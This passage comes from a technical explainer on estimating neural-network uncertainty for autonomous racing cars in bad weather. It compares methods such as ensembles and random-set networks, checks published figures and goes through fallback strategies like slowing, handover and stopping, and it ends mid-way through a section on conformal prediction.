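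Pixel values stop at 255, so a real image can move only a limited distance from the training data. The argument shows only that nothing in the network keeps confidence low far from that data, and it does not predict higher confidence in every kind of bad weather. Fog pulls all the pixels towards the same grey, which may shrink the differences between scores, while a water drop on the lens adds edges and bright spots that may widen them.

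Training also widens the differences between scores. The usual training loss for one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Raising the probability of the correct colour from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the network's answer was already right. Training therefore favours ever larger gaps between scores on clean data, and the network may also produce large gaps on wet images.

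*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an ordinary network classified a rotated handwritten 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence. The entropy of that prediction was 0.006, so an alarm triggered by high entropy would have missed the error. The researchers picked this digit as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### Cones that get no box

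A detector produces many candidate boxes for each image, gives each a confidence, and discards those below a threshold the team chooses. When fog fades a cone, every candidate over it may fall below the threshold, leaving no box from which to calculate entropy.

The average uncertainty of a frame can fall as perception gets worse. Suppose a detector finds ten cones, seven near ones with an entropy of 0.1 bits each and three faint distant ones with 0.9 bits each. The average is 0.34 bits. If thicker fog then hides the distant cones but doesn't change the entropy of the near ones, the average drops to 0.1 bits, and a monitor based on the average would rate the foggier frame as safer.

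A team can recover some of these cones by keeping low-scoring candidates and treating a cluster of them as a warning. Where the detector produced no candidate at all, the team needs evidence from outside the image model, such as a lidar return from the same spot or a cone already in the map. A whole-image classifier avoids this problem, but a classifier that names the colour of a single cone does not, because on a car it would run only on cones the detector had already found.

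### More than one opinion from the same training images

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally stop using it when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they keep using it, run the same image through the network perhaps 20 times, and average the results. Each run uses a slightly different network, and wide disagreement between the runs is a sign that the training data were not enough to determine the answer.

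A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among separate networks. Researchers train several networks, usually about five, from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The networks tend to agree on images like those in the training set and to agree less on others.

Disagreement between networks separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which a single entropy value mixes together. For example, if five networks classify one cone, three might give blue a probability of 0.95 while two give yellow 0.95. The average probability of blue is then 0.59, and the entropy of that average is 0.98 bits. Each network's own entropy is 0.29 bits. The difference, 0.69 bits, comes from disagreement and measures epistemic uncertainty. If all five networks had given blue 0.59, the entropy of the average would again be 0.98 bits, but the disagreement would be zero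 and the uncertainty would be aleatoric. This method works only if the networks disagree on unfamiliar images, and five networks trained on the same dry-weather images can make the same mistake in the rain.

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The Laplace approximation, a version that takes little compute, starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Where the loss rises slowly, many other weights would have fitted the training images almost as well, so the distribution is wide. The Laplace-bridge Bayesian network (LB-BNN) converts the resulting spread in the network's class scores into a distribution over class probabilities.

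Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. With K classes and evidence eₖ, the probability of class k and the overall uncertainty u are

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S and u = K / S, with S = Σ(eⱼ + 1)

For three cone colours, no evidence gives each colour a probability of one third and u = 1. Evidence of 9 for each colour gives the same probabilities, but u = 0.1 because the network has much more evidence. Ordinary entropy is 1.58 bits in both cases. The method's weakness is in its training. Manchingal and colleagues cite work showing that many of the usual loss functions do not make epistemic uncertainty shrink as the training data grow, as it should by definition. Some versions also need examples of unfamiliar images during training, and a team cannot collect every kind in advance.

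The methods differ greatly in running time. Manchingal and colleagues timed several on the same type of network, ResNet50. The last column gives the distance a car travels in that time at 30 km/h.

| Method | Time per image | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.91 ms | 1.6 cm |
| Random-set network | 1.91 ms | 1.6 cm |
| LB-BNN | 7.11 ms | 6 cm |
| Bayesian network over functions (FSVI) | 340 ms | 2.8 m |
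| Deep ensemble of five networks | 13,164 ms | 110 m |

The ensemble's 13 seconds probably include some overhead, such as loading the networks, and are almost certainly not a property of the method. Five networks at 1.91 ms each should take about 10 ms, and the ensemble's training time of 427 minutes matches five networks at 85 minutes each. The Oxford Brookes group later used the 13-second figure to argue that ensembles are impractical in the real world, but it is not a good reason for a racing team to rule them out. The same group timed an evidential network at 6.12 ms. All these times come from a data-centre graphics card, so a car's computer would probably be slower. The 2023 comparison leaves out Monte Carlo dropout, which Manchingal and colleagues consider superseded and computationally demanding to train on large networks.

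### Do the methods stay honest when the images change?

By 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to estimate uncertainty, but Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google knew of no rigorous, large-scale comparison of them under distribution shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) introduced a benchmark to compare them and measured how shift affects both accuracy and calibration. Both matter for a racing car, because a controller can still act sensibly on a network that loses accuracy in the rain as long as the network's confidence falls too.

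Later comparisons often check calibration only on images from the same source as the training images. Manchingal and colleagues report the expected calibration error on such images. This measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the error was 0.067 for an ordinary network, 0.059 for the LB-BNN, 0.0484 for the random-set network and 0.0482 for the deep ensemble. The paper describes the random-set network as having the lowest error. That was true on handwritten digits and on the much larger ImageNet collection, but on CIFAR-10 the ensemble's error was about the same or slightly lower.

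The same paper does include a test of accuracy under gradual change. The researchers added random noise to handwritten digits in steps. At a noise level of 0.3, the LB-BNN was right 95% of the time, the random-set network 85% and the ordinary network 79%. At 0.7 the figures were 31%, 37% and 28%, which put the random-set network first. A racing team could therefore choose a different method depending on whether it ran its comparison in drizzle or in a downpour.

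### How a random-set network works

An ordinary classifier assigns probability to single classes. A random-set neural network (RS-NN) can also support a set such as {blue, yellow}, meaning the cone is one of the two but there is not enough evidence to tell which. Manchingal and colleagues replace only the last layers and the training loss of an existing network, so the method adds no measurable time.

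The researchers first choose which sets of classes to use, because ten classes have 1,024 subsets and a hundred have about 10³⁰, far too many for each to have its own output. They run the training images through an ordinary network and compress the list of numbers it computes just before its answer to three, so that each image becomes a point in space. They then draw an ellipsoid around 95% of each class's points and rank sets of classes by how much their ellipsoids overlap. For ten classes, they keep the 20 sets with the most overlap and the ten single classes, which makes 30 outputs. The selection took two minutes on CIFAR-10.

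Three cone colours form only seven non-empty sets, so a cone classifier can keep them all. With more classes, the choice of sets depends on which classes look alike in the training images. If a team trains on clean data, the chosen sets may leave out a pair of classes that are hard to tell apart only in fog.

The next step is to train the network to output a belief for every chosen set. The belief in a set is the total support for the classes in it. If the cone is blue, the correct belief is 1 for every set that contains blue and 0 for the rest. No training example is labelled "blue or yellow", but the pair gains support because the network learns that a cone is one of the two more easily than it learns which one.

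Software then works out the mass of each set, the support that belongs to the set as a whole and to none of its parts. Belief adds up masses, and subtraction reverses the sum:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B contained in A

m({blue, yellow}) = Bel({blue, yellow}) − Bel({blue}) − Bel({yellow})

For a single class, mass and belief are equal. In a valid belief function, no mass is negative and the masses add up to 1.

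A controller needs ordinary probabilities, so the software divides the mass of each set equally among its members to get what are called pignistic probabilities. For example, if the masses are 0.5 for {blue}, 0.1 for {orange} and 0.4 for {blue, yellow}, blue gets 0.5 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.7, while yellow gets 0.2 and orange 0.1. The entropy of these probabilities is 1.16 bits.

The masses also give a range for the true probability of blue, from 0.5 if all the shared mass belongs to yellow to 0.9 if it all belongs to blue. The width of that range for the most likely class, here 0.4, is the network's measure of epistemic uncertainty. The average width was 0.007 on CIFAR-10 images, 0.26 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.59 on photographs of landscapes and buildings. House numbers, landscapes and buildings are not among the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

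### A cone between yellow and blue

The Oxford Brookes group trained an RS-NN on pictures of racing cones and published the full output for two of them. One was an easy blue cone with an entropy of practically zero. The other got probabilities of 0.506 for yellow, 0.391 for blue and 0.103 for orange. Its entropy is

H = 0.506 × 0.983 + 0.391 × 1.356 + 0.103 × 3.272 ≈ 1.37 bits

which is close to the maximum for three classes, 1.58. A planner could treat this cone's colour as unknown.

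The beliefs behind those probabilities do not form a valid belief function. The table gives the published beliefs and the masses calculated from them by subtraction.

| Set | Belief | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| {yellow} | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| {blue} | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| {orange} | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| {orange, yellow} | 0.903 | 0.250 |
| {blue, orange} | 0.849 | 0.371 |
| {blue, yellow} | 1.000 | −0.131 |
| all three | 1.000 | −0.621 |

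The group's list shows only the five non-negative masses, which add up to 1.75 instead of 1. The published probabilities come from all seven masses. For yellow, 0.654 + 0.250/2 − 0.131/2 − 0.621/3 gives 0.506, which matches the group's table, and the same calculation reproduces the figures for blue and orange.

Negative masses make the output impossible to interpret as intended. For this cone, the network gives yellow a minimum probability of 0.654 and blue a minimum of 0.478. These add up to 1.13, so no set of probabilities can satisfy both, and the range that is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty does not exist. The final figure for yellow, 0.506, is also below its minimum.

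Manchingal and colleagues anticipate the problem. Their training loss penalizes negative masses and masses that add up to more than 1. The second penalty is zero here, because the masses add up to 1 once the negative ones are included. The first has a weight of only 0.001 in their main experiments, where a higher weight lowered accuracy. If an output is still invalid after training, they set its negative masses to zero and give whatever remains of the total of 1 to the set of all classes. That repair does not work on this cone, because the positive masses already add up to more than 1.

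Rescaling the positive masses to add up to 1 would work, giving yellow 0.44, blue 0.38 and orange 0.18, with an entropy of 1.49 bits. The colours keep the same ranking and the entropy is a little higher, so an alarm based on entropy would probably treat the cone in the same way. An alarm based on the width of the range would have no valid width to measure. A version that forces every mass to be positive had an accuracy of 92.5% on CIFAR-10, instead of 93.5%. For a safety monitor, losing one point of accuracy may be acceptable if the output then always keeps its meaning in the theory.

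### Weather and cone colours on familiar images

The group compared an RS-NN with an LB-BNN and an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) on three collections of images:

- Cones from its own racing team, in blue, yellow and orange, with 1,059 images for training and 455 for testing.
- Weather images from the racing team's test tracks, labelled sunny, rain, cloud, droplet or night, with 3,468 for training and 868 for testing.
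- Road images that draw on the open dataset of Waymo, the US driverless-taxi company, labelled clear, cloud, overcast, partial, rain or sunny, with 158,081 for training and 39,987 for testing.

The confidence figures in the table are averages.

| Images | Network | Correct | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo weather | CNN | 71.5% | 0.888 | 0.977 |
| | LB-BNN | 70.9% | 0.644 | 0.846 |
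| | RS-NN | 76.3% | 0.554 | 0.966 |
| Racing weather | CNN | 83.4% | 0.841 | 0.964 |
| | LB-BNN | 88.8% | 0.730 | 0.954 |
| | RS-NN | 96.4% | 0.692 | 0.990 |
| Cone colours | CNN | 96.9% | 0.717 | 0.958 |
| | LB-BNN | 98.7% | 0.787 | 0.838 |
| | RS-NN | 99.8% | 0.589 | 0.922 |

The Waymo rows are the best evidence here that an uncertainty method can expose mistakes. The CNN was wrong on more than a quarter of the images, and its average confidence on those was only 0.09 lower than on the rest. For the RS-NN, the difference was 0.41. The RS-NN was also the most accurate network on all three collections.

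The cone result is much weaker than it looks. An accuracy of 99.78% on 455 images means one mistake, so the RS-NN's average confidence when wrong may come from a single image. The CNN made 14 mistakes on the cones, and the RS-NN made about 31 on the racing weather images. Consecutive frames from one drive also look nearly the same, so if the group put such frames in both the training and test sets, the test partly measured memorization.

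Some of the published figures are inconsistent. A prediction whose top probability is p must have an entropy of at least 2(1 − p) bits. The RS-NN classified all but one of the test cones correctly, with an average confidence of 0.922 on those it got right, so its average entropy on them must be at least 0.156 bits. The group reports 0.019 bits. The RS-NN and LB-BNN figures for the Waymo images fail the same check. Perhaps the confidence and entropy columns come from different runs, or the negative masses distorted one of them. The published spread of the LB-BNN's confidence on correctly classified Waymo images is also impossible if it is a standard deviation. It is ±0.732, but numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.846 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.36. The large differences in confidence between the networks may well be real, but a team should recompute them before basing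 a threshold on them.

### Trained on one collection, tested on the other

Distribution shift is the harder test. The group trained the three networks on the 3,468 racing images and tested them on about 30,000 Waymo images, using the labels that both collections share (sunny, rain and cloud). It then trained them on the Waymo images and tested them on the racing images.

| Network | Racing to Waymo: correct | Average entropy | Waymo to racing: correct | Average entropy |
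|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 63.8% | 0.370 | 38.1% | 0.498 |
| LB-BNN | 61.8% | 0.443 | 28.6% | 0.287 |
| RS-NN | 75.5% | 0.659 | 78.5% | 1.163 |

The RS-NN leads by about 12 points in one direction and 40 in the other. The LB-BNN failed as a safeguard because it misread most of the racing images, yet its average entropy was lower on them than in the other test.

The gap in the second direction may be overstated. A network trained on the Waymo images has six possible answers, and "clear" and "overcast" mean nearly the same as "sunny" and "cloud". If the scoring counted "clear" as a mistake on a sunny racing image, some of the CNN's and the LB-BNN's errors were only differences in wording, though that would not explain why the RS-NN avoided them. The group gives no spread for the accuracies and may have run each experiment only once. All the evidence for the 40-point lead comes from the group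 itself.

The same overlap in meaning between classes complicates another finding. When the networks trained on racing images were tested on three Waymo classes absent from their training data (clear, overcast and partial), the RS-NN's entropy stayed high while the LB-BNN's was mostly near zero. The group counts this in the RS-NN's favour, but a network that labels an overcast sky "cloud" with low entropy has not made a mistake that matters for driving.

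The label lists also limit how far the results apply to racing. Neither collection has a class for fog or glare, and "sunny" covers driving with the sun behind the car as well as straight into it. A summary of the group's findings mentions strong results in fog, rain and snow, but neither list includes fog or snow. The "droplet" label is closest to the wet-lens tests in which cone detectors lost much of their accuracy, but only the racing collection has it, so the test on shared classes leaves it out.

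### Higher entropy is not error detection

The group treats higher average entropy on unfamiliar images as better, but an average cannot show whether entropy is higher on the images a network misreads. Two networks could each misread 25 images out of 100, one with an entropy of 1.2 bits on every image and the other with 1.2 bits on its mistakes and 0.2 on the rest, an average of 0.45. The first has the higher average, but its entropy cannot be used to tell its mistakes from its correct readings. The second network's entropy would reveal every error without false alarms.

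The RS-NN's result on the racing images is closer to the first network's than its accuracy suggests. Its entropy averaged 1.163 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.359. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its average, at least 77% of the values were above 0.5 bits. Only 21.5% of the answers were wrong, so an alarm set at 0.5 bits would have gone off on at least 71% of the images the network read correctly. A team could easily choose that setting, since the same kind of network averaged only 0.160 bits on the Waymo images it was trained for. A higher threshold might separate right answers from wrong ones well, but whether one exists cannot be determined from the published averages.

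The group gives no confidence figures for the cross-collection tests, saying that such measures are "not directly applicable" there. But the correct answers are known for the shared classes, since the group reports accuracy on them. The table could therefore have included confidence for correct and wrong predictions separately, which is the measurement a racing safeguard most needs.

For the Waymo images under familiar conditions, the same inequality gives a rough idea of how an alarm might perform if it went off whenever confidence was below 0.75. This takes the published spreads as standard deviations. With the RS-NN, the alarm would catch at least 52% of the errors and go off on at most 19% of the correct answers. With the CNN, it would catch at most 55% of the errors. The RS-NN looks better, but its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly one in five correct frames. At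 30 frames a second, one in five is about six false alarms every second, while one in a thousand is about one every half-minute. The tables contain no false-alarm rate, so a team cannot tell from them which to expect.

A better summary is the AUROC. Applied to errors, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Manchingal and colleagues use it for a related question, whether uncertainty separates familiar images from those of another collection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the RS-NN and the CNN scored 94.9% and 93.1% respectively against house numbers, and 97.4% and 87.8% against the landscapes and buildings. These tests measure whether uncertainty reveals a new subject, but with a wet cone the network has to notice a change in the appearance of a familiar one.

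The same paper includes a much harder test, ImageNet-O, which consists of pictures that belong to none of a network's classes but that a trained network had assigned to one of them with high confidence. The RS-NN's AUROC fell to 60.4% and the CNN's to 54.3%. Because these images were chosen for fooling a network, they don't represent images in general, but they are representative of the confident errors that a safeguard is meant to catch.

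On CIFAR-10, Manchingal and colleagues plotted the width of the RS-NN's probability range for right and wrong answers. The widths cluster near zero for right answers and spread over larger values for wrong ones. Entropy shows the same tendency, including on noisy and rotated pictures. The paper presents these results only as plots and doesn't report what share of errors a given threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

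### Recognising the weather with camera, lidar and radar

Another approach adds sensors instead of estimating uncertainty. The 2021 survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes early weather classifiers that judged whether a single photograph showed clear weather, and later ones that used lidar alone or with a camera. Albashir, Pernickel and colleagues (2026) combine camera, lidar and radar in *LRC-WeatherNet*, which they believe is the first system to do so for real-time weather classification in driving.

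The network turns the lidar and radar returns from the 50 m ahead of the car into a top-down image. One branch processes this image, another processes the camera image, and each produces a list of 1,280 numbers. A small extra layer, the gate, uses both lists to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each number and multiplies the number by it, so the network can vary how much it relies on each source from scene to scene. The final layers turn the weighted lists into a label.

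Albashir and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals the errors, using road images from Michigan State University. They kept all frames from any one drive in the same training, validation or test set. The nine classes combine season and weather.

| Input | Correct on test images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 27.3% | 3.79 ms |
| Lidar | 56.3% | 3.52 ms |
| Lidar and radar | 61.1% | 4.21 ms |
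| Camera | 77.9% | 4.86 ms |
| All three | 86.7% | 7.13 ms |

The camera was the best single sensor by far, and lidar and radar together added nearly nine points. The camera-only network scored 92.0% on the validation images but 14 points lower on the test images, while the combined network lost only seven. Lidar and radar thus seem to help when the drives change, which is the kind of shift that matters here. The paper gives the running time as 7.13 ms in its results and 8.27 ms in its discussion, both on a workstation graphics card. A version with a more elaborate lidar branch reached 87.8% but took 64 ms.

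Each sensor's accuracy on these classes is a poor measure of how well it copes with bad weather. Of the nine classes, only one is rain and two are snow. The rest are seasons and times of day, such as late summer and sunset, which a camera recognises by leaf colour and light. There is no fog class, and Albashir and colleagues list dense fog and night-time snow among the conditions missing from the data. The 27% accuracy for radar therefore reflects how little radar registers of autumn leaves, and does not measure whether it can find an obstacle in fog.

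The gate's weights don't measure sensor reliability either. Albashir and colleagues write that lidar and radar count for more in visually ambiguous scenes and the camera in clear ones, but their two published examples show the opposite. In a snowy scene with flat light and little contrast, the gate gave the camera 0.64 and the other branch 0.35. In a clear daytime scene, it gave the camera 0.43 and the other branch 0.56. The gate learned which source helps identify the season, and snow on the ground is easy to see. A racing team that used the camera's weight to decide how far to trust its cone detector could therefore trust the detector more in snow.

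Albashir and colleagues do not test any measure of uncertainty. Their network misclassifies about one test image in seven or eight, and they give no figures for its confidence on those images. The RS-NN's output layer can be added to existing networks, so a team could add it to the combined network and measure both errors and uncertainty, though neither group has tried this. Even a perfect weather label would leave out much of the information needed to drive. For example, two frames can both be correctly labeled "rain" when one comes from a clean lens and the other from a lens with a drop covering the outer cones of the next bend.

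## How uncertainty can slow, switch or stop the car, in theory

An uncertainty score can protect a car only if software turns it into a change of speed or control before the car reaches the stretch of track that the network misread. The software estimates how uncertain the latest reading is, compares the estimate with a threshold, waits to see whether the alarm persists over several frames, sends a command, and later decides when normal driving can resume.

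A rule that requires three alarms in a row delays the command by 0.2 seconds at ten decisions a second. A car at 14 m/s covers 2.8 m in that time. The delay from sensor to actuator, 277 ms on the Oxford Brookes car, is additional.

If the same uncertainty threshold starts and ends a slowdown, a score that hovers around it makes the car brake and accelerate repeatedly. A lower threshold for ending the slowdown avoids this. For example, the software could slow the car when entropy rises above 2 bits and let it speed up again only after entropy has stayed below 1.5 bits for a second.

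### How fast a car can go for the distance it sees

Suppose the camera reliably shows the next d metres of track. The car travels at speed v for a reaction time t, covering v·t. It then brakes at a constant rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which covers v²/(2a). The car can just stop within the track it sees when

v·t + v²/(2a) = d, so v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

The table applies the formula with a reaction time of 0.3 s. The distances and braking rates are assumptions for illustration.

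| Condition | Sight distance d | Braking rate a | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 40 m | 10 m/s² | 25 m/s (92 km/h) |
| Short sight, dry track | 20 m | 10 m/s² | 17 m/s (62 km/h) |
| Clear view, wet track | 40 m | 6 m/s² | 20 m/s (73 km/h) |
| Rain | 20 m | 6 m/s² | 14 m/s (50 km/h) |

The extra 0.2 s for three alarms in a row would lower the speed in the last row by about 1 m/s.

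An alarm may come too late to help. A car that drives into this rain at 25 m/s needs about 60 m to stop. Its last clear frame showed only 40 m of track, so even if it plans the stop from that frame, it will still be travelling at about 15 m/s when it reaches the end of the track it saw. To avoid this risk, the car has to slow before the camera fails.

The limit matters most on the first lap. Once the car has a map, it can drive into a bend it cannot yet see, if it knows its own position and nobody has moved the cones. Bends also tighten the limit, because tyres share their grip between turning and braking. A car that uses 8 of its 10 m/s² of grip to turn has only √(10² − 8²) = 6 m/s² left for braking.

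Camera uncertainty relates to d but not to a. After a shower, the lens may be clean and the network rightly confident while the track is still slippery, and at dusk the network may be uncertain even though the track is dry and the tyres have full grip. Racing teams therefore estimate grip separately. *Mission Performance* (2026) describes software that set the pace of a car in the A2RL races of late 2025. The software took its grip estimate from a dedicated module and raised the pace step by step after the first full-speed lap. The tyres had cooled slightly during two slow laps before that lap, and no camera would have shown the change.

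### Four ways to fall back

Each fallback depends on some part of the car still working.

| Fallback | What must still work | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The camera, at closer range | A drop on the lens hides the cone at any distance |
| Rely on another sensor | A sensor that the weather has not affected | Fog or rain weakens both sensors |
| Hand over to another controller | The car's estimate of its position | The handover comes too late |
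| Stop | The brakes, and enough clear track | The car leaves the track or blocks it |

Slowing from 14 to 7 m/s cuts the braking distance to a quarter and doubles the number of readings per metre. The Oxford Brookes car slows using a five-step rule that lowers the requested speed as entropy rises. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, considers on-off fallbacks too cautious at highway speeds. It describes a newer controller that widens its safety margin continuously as the network's epistemic uncertainty rises. This controller can respond before uncertainty reaches a set threshold, but its margin will be too small if the uncertainty estimate is too low.

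The review also covers a method for a robot that navigates by camera and inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration). When vision fails, the robot switches to a policy that uses only the inertial sensors. A racing car could follow its remembered path in the same way, but not for long. After five seconds, an accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² grows into a position error of ½ × 0.1 × 5², or 1.25 m, and the edge of a 3 m track is 1.5 m from its centre. Wheel-speed sensors would slow the growth of this error, but none of these sensors can detect a bend the car hasn't yet seen.

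Handing over to another controller is safe only if a workable plan exists before the failure. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a method in which the computer makes two plans at every step, a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that uses only sensors that will remain reliable. Both plans must begin with the same command. The fallback plan must end in a "recovery set", a set of states where the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. For a racing car, one such state is standing still on the track. The fallback plan must also work for every position that fits the camera's normal error. If the alarm sounds, the vehicle carries out the last fallback plan made before the alarm.

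This makes the vehicle more cautious before anything has gone wrong. Under this rule, a racing car would have to drive slowly enough to stop on track it has already seen, which is the sight-distance limit again. In one simulated example, a drone that looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed came down in a forbidden zone.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, worked out when a racing car can still switch safely from an aggressive racing line to a conservative one. They prove nothing about the aggressive driving. Instead, they certify a "tube" round the conservative line, a set of positions and sideways speeds from which a second controller can return to that line. If L(0) is the deviation at the switch, measured by a formula that combines position and sideways speed, then T seconds later it satisfies

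L(T) ≤ L(0) · exp(−γT)

where γ is the guaranteed rate of return. On their full-size car, the tube was 0.5e² + 1.5ė² ≤ 1. Here e is the sideways distance from the conservative line in metres and ė is the rate at which it changes in m/s. The car can thus be up to 1.41 m off the line if it is not drifting, or drift at up to 0.82 m/s if it is on the line.

About ten times a second, the monitor checks the aggressive plan for the next five seconds. If successive plans leave the tube at about the same place, it schedules a switch before that point and allows half a second for the handover. In one case it forecast the exit 1.68 s ahead and switched at 0.75 s.

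The car made eight such switches in a 30-minute run in the rain at up to 20 m/s, and each time it settled close to the conservative line. Berrueta and colleagues report no laps on the aggressive line without the monitor, so some of the switches may not have prevented a crash. The switch also goes only one way, because they have no proven rule for returning to the aggressive line.

Their trigger is a forecast of how far the car will deviate, not uncertainty about the camera's output. If perception errors placed the whole track half a metre too far to the left, both lines could shift with it, and the forecast would look normal. A camera alarm would have to detect this kind of error.

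Even stopping, which seems the safest choice, needs some parts of the system to work. Hoffmann and colleagues describe three levels on their A2RL car. In a "safe stop", the car brakes while still replanning its path. In an "emergency stop", it follows the last safe emergency path and brakes as hard as possible. In a "hard emergency", when driving autonomously is no longer safe, it applies all the brakes and sets the steering straight. This needs no perception, but a car that brakes in a straight line for 20 m in a bend of 50 m radius ends up nearly 4 m outside the curve, so on a student track 3 m wide it would hit the cones.

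*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes another full-size racing car with a "degradation" mode between normal driving and an emergency stop, in which the car drives more slowly and plans conservatively. Its safety layer responds to lost sensor data, conflicting speed measurements, and large gaps between estimated and measured motion, but not to image uncertainty.

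### Missed failures and needless alarms

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also triggers more false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes ten decisions a second over an 80-second lap, 800 in all, and raises a false alarm on 1% of them. That is about eight false alarms a lap. If each one adds half a second, the lap takes four seconds, or 5%, longer.

The best threshold depends on how much time each mistake loses. If slowing loses half a second and leaving the track loses the equivalent of 100 seconds, slowing is the better choice whenever the chance of leaving the track is above 0.5/100, or 0.5%. This calculation needs a probability of failure, which entropy doesn't provide. A team would have to measure how often the network is wrong at each level of entropy in each type of weather.

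Requiring several alarms in a row before the car slows would make needless slowing rare if errors were independent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per decision, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. At 800 decisions a lap, the car would slow needlessly about once in 1,250 laps.

But successive frames, like repeated sightings of a cone, are not independent. At 14 m/s and ten frames a second, the car moves only 1.4 m between frames, so whatever triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger one in the next. If the eight false alarms come in two runs of four frames, the car still slows down twice under the three-in-a-row rule.

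Missed failures cluster in the same way. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on 80% of misread frames. If frames were independent, the chance that it misses five in a row would be 0.2⁵, about one in 3,000. On a real track, if the network misreads a bend with low entropy in one frame, entropy may stay low until the car is almost in the bend. The three-in-a-row rule also misses some failures. Even with independent frames, it has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of triggering within the first three misread frames. Requiring two alarms in three frames raises this to 90%. Because errors cluster, teams should count false alarms and missed failures per lap or per bend, using whole drives that they kept out of training.

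### Planning for several versions of the road

In *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025) assume that the camera is always slightly wrong about the road. Their controller therefore chooses commands that work for several possible versions of the road, without using an alarm.

The camera records colour and depth. An edge-finding program picks out the painted centre line, and the depth readings turn each of its pixels into a point on the ground. The software then fits a smooth road to these noisy points. It describes the road by its curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend, at each distance s along the centre line:

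κ(s) = κ₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−cᵢ(s − bᵢ)))

Each term in the sum is a smooth step in curvature, with size aᵢ, location bᵢ and abruptness cᵢ. A straight that leads into a bend of 0.5 m radius needs one step with a = 2 per metre. Adding up the curvature along the road gives the road's direction, and adding up short moves in that direction gives its shape. The software looks for the parameters that bring this shape closest to the measured points, while limiting the curvature to 4 per metre in either direction.

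The software adds a later frame to the map only if at least 30 of its points lie within 5 cm of the existing map and at least 30 others extend it. Otherwise it keeps the old map, so a frame that matches the earlier ones poorly has no effect.

The next stage represents the uncertainty as a set of possible centre lines. The researchers measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one line and the nearest point on the other. The worst error in their simulated tests was 8.8 cm, so they assume that the true centre line lies within 10 cm of the estimate. The software randomly changes the curvature parameters 100 times to generate lines, and discards any that deviate from the estimate by more than 10 cm. It keeps the four or nine remaining lines that deviate most, and adds the estimate to the set.

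The controller uses model predictive control, which plans a series of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. It plans 35 steps ahead, a little over a second, and replans 30 times a second. A single series of steering and throttle commands must keep the car within the edges of all five or ten versions of the road. The plan can't extend beyond the road the camera has already captured. It favours low speed at the end of the plan but does not require the car to be able to stop there, so it is less strict than the sight-distance formula.

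Trisovic and colleagues tested the controller in a simulator, with a miniature car on a road 50 cm wide. The table shows the results of ten runs per setting on one of two tracks.

| Versions of the road | Average distance from true centre line | Largest distance in any run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the estimate only) | 4.4 cm | 22.6 cm |
| 5 | 3.5 cm | 21.1 cm |
| 10 | 3.4 cm | 17.6 cm |

The road's edge is 25 cm from the centre line, so the car's centre of gravity stayed on the road in every row of the table. Caution widened the car's smallest margin from about 2 cm to 7 cm. One of the paper's figures shows a car without this caution crossing the edge, but the table doesn't include a count of such crossings.

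More caution did not always reduce the car's largest deviation. On the other track, with five versions of the road, the researchers varied the assumed error. The largest deviation was 22.6 cm with an assumed error of 5 cm, 19.0 cm at 10 cm, 21.6 cm at 15 cm and 22.4 cm at 20 cm. They suggest that versions far from the estimate can make the plan worse at difficult points. However, the average of each run's largest deviation was lowest at 20 cm, and the differences were small compared with the spread between runs, so there is only weak evidence that 10 cm is best. The car was slightly slower, averaging 1.47 m/s instead of 1.49.

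They also ran the road-fitting software on real images from an F1TENTH model car on a track 1 m wide. The largest error in the raw points was 1.5 m, and fitting a smooth road cut it to 29 cm, still 58% of the distance from the centre line to the edge. The images came from an earlier drive, so the estimates never steered the real car. On the model car's computer, the controller took at most 24 ms to plan with ten versions of the road, which fits within the 33 ms between frames.

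The method has no formal safety guarantee and was not tested in bad weather. The tests also assumed a flat road of known width and a known car position. The assumed error is a fixed number, so a value chosen in clear conditions would probably be too small in rain. Trisovic and colleagues propose adjusting it during the drive according to how badly the measured points fit the road. They treat uncertainty about friction as a separate problem because it concerns the car's motion rather than the road's position.

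### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a worst error picked from tests with a bound that has a stated probability of holding. A team drives n calibration laps on which it knows the true position of the track, and records the largest perception error of each lap. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

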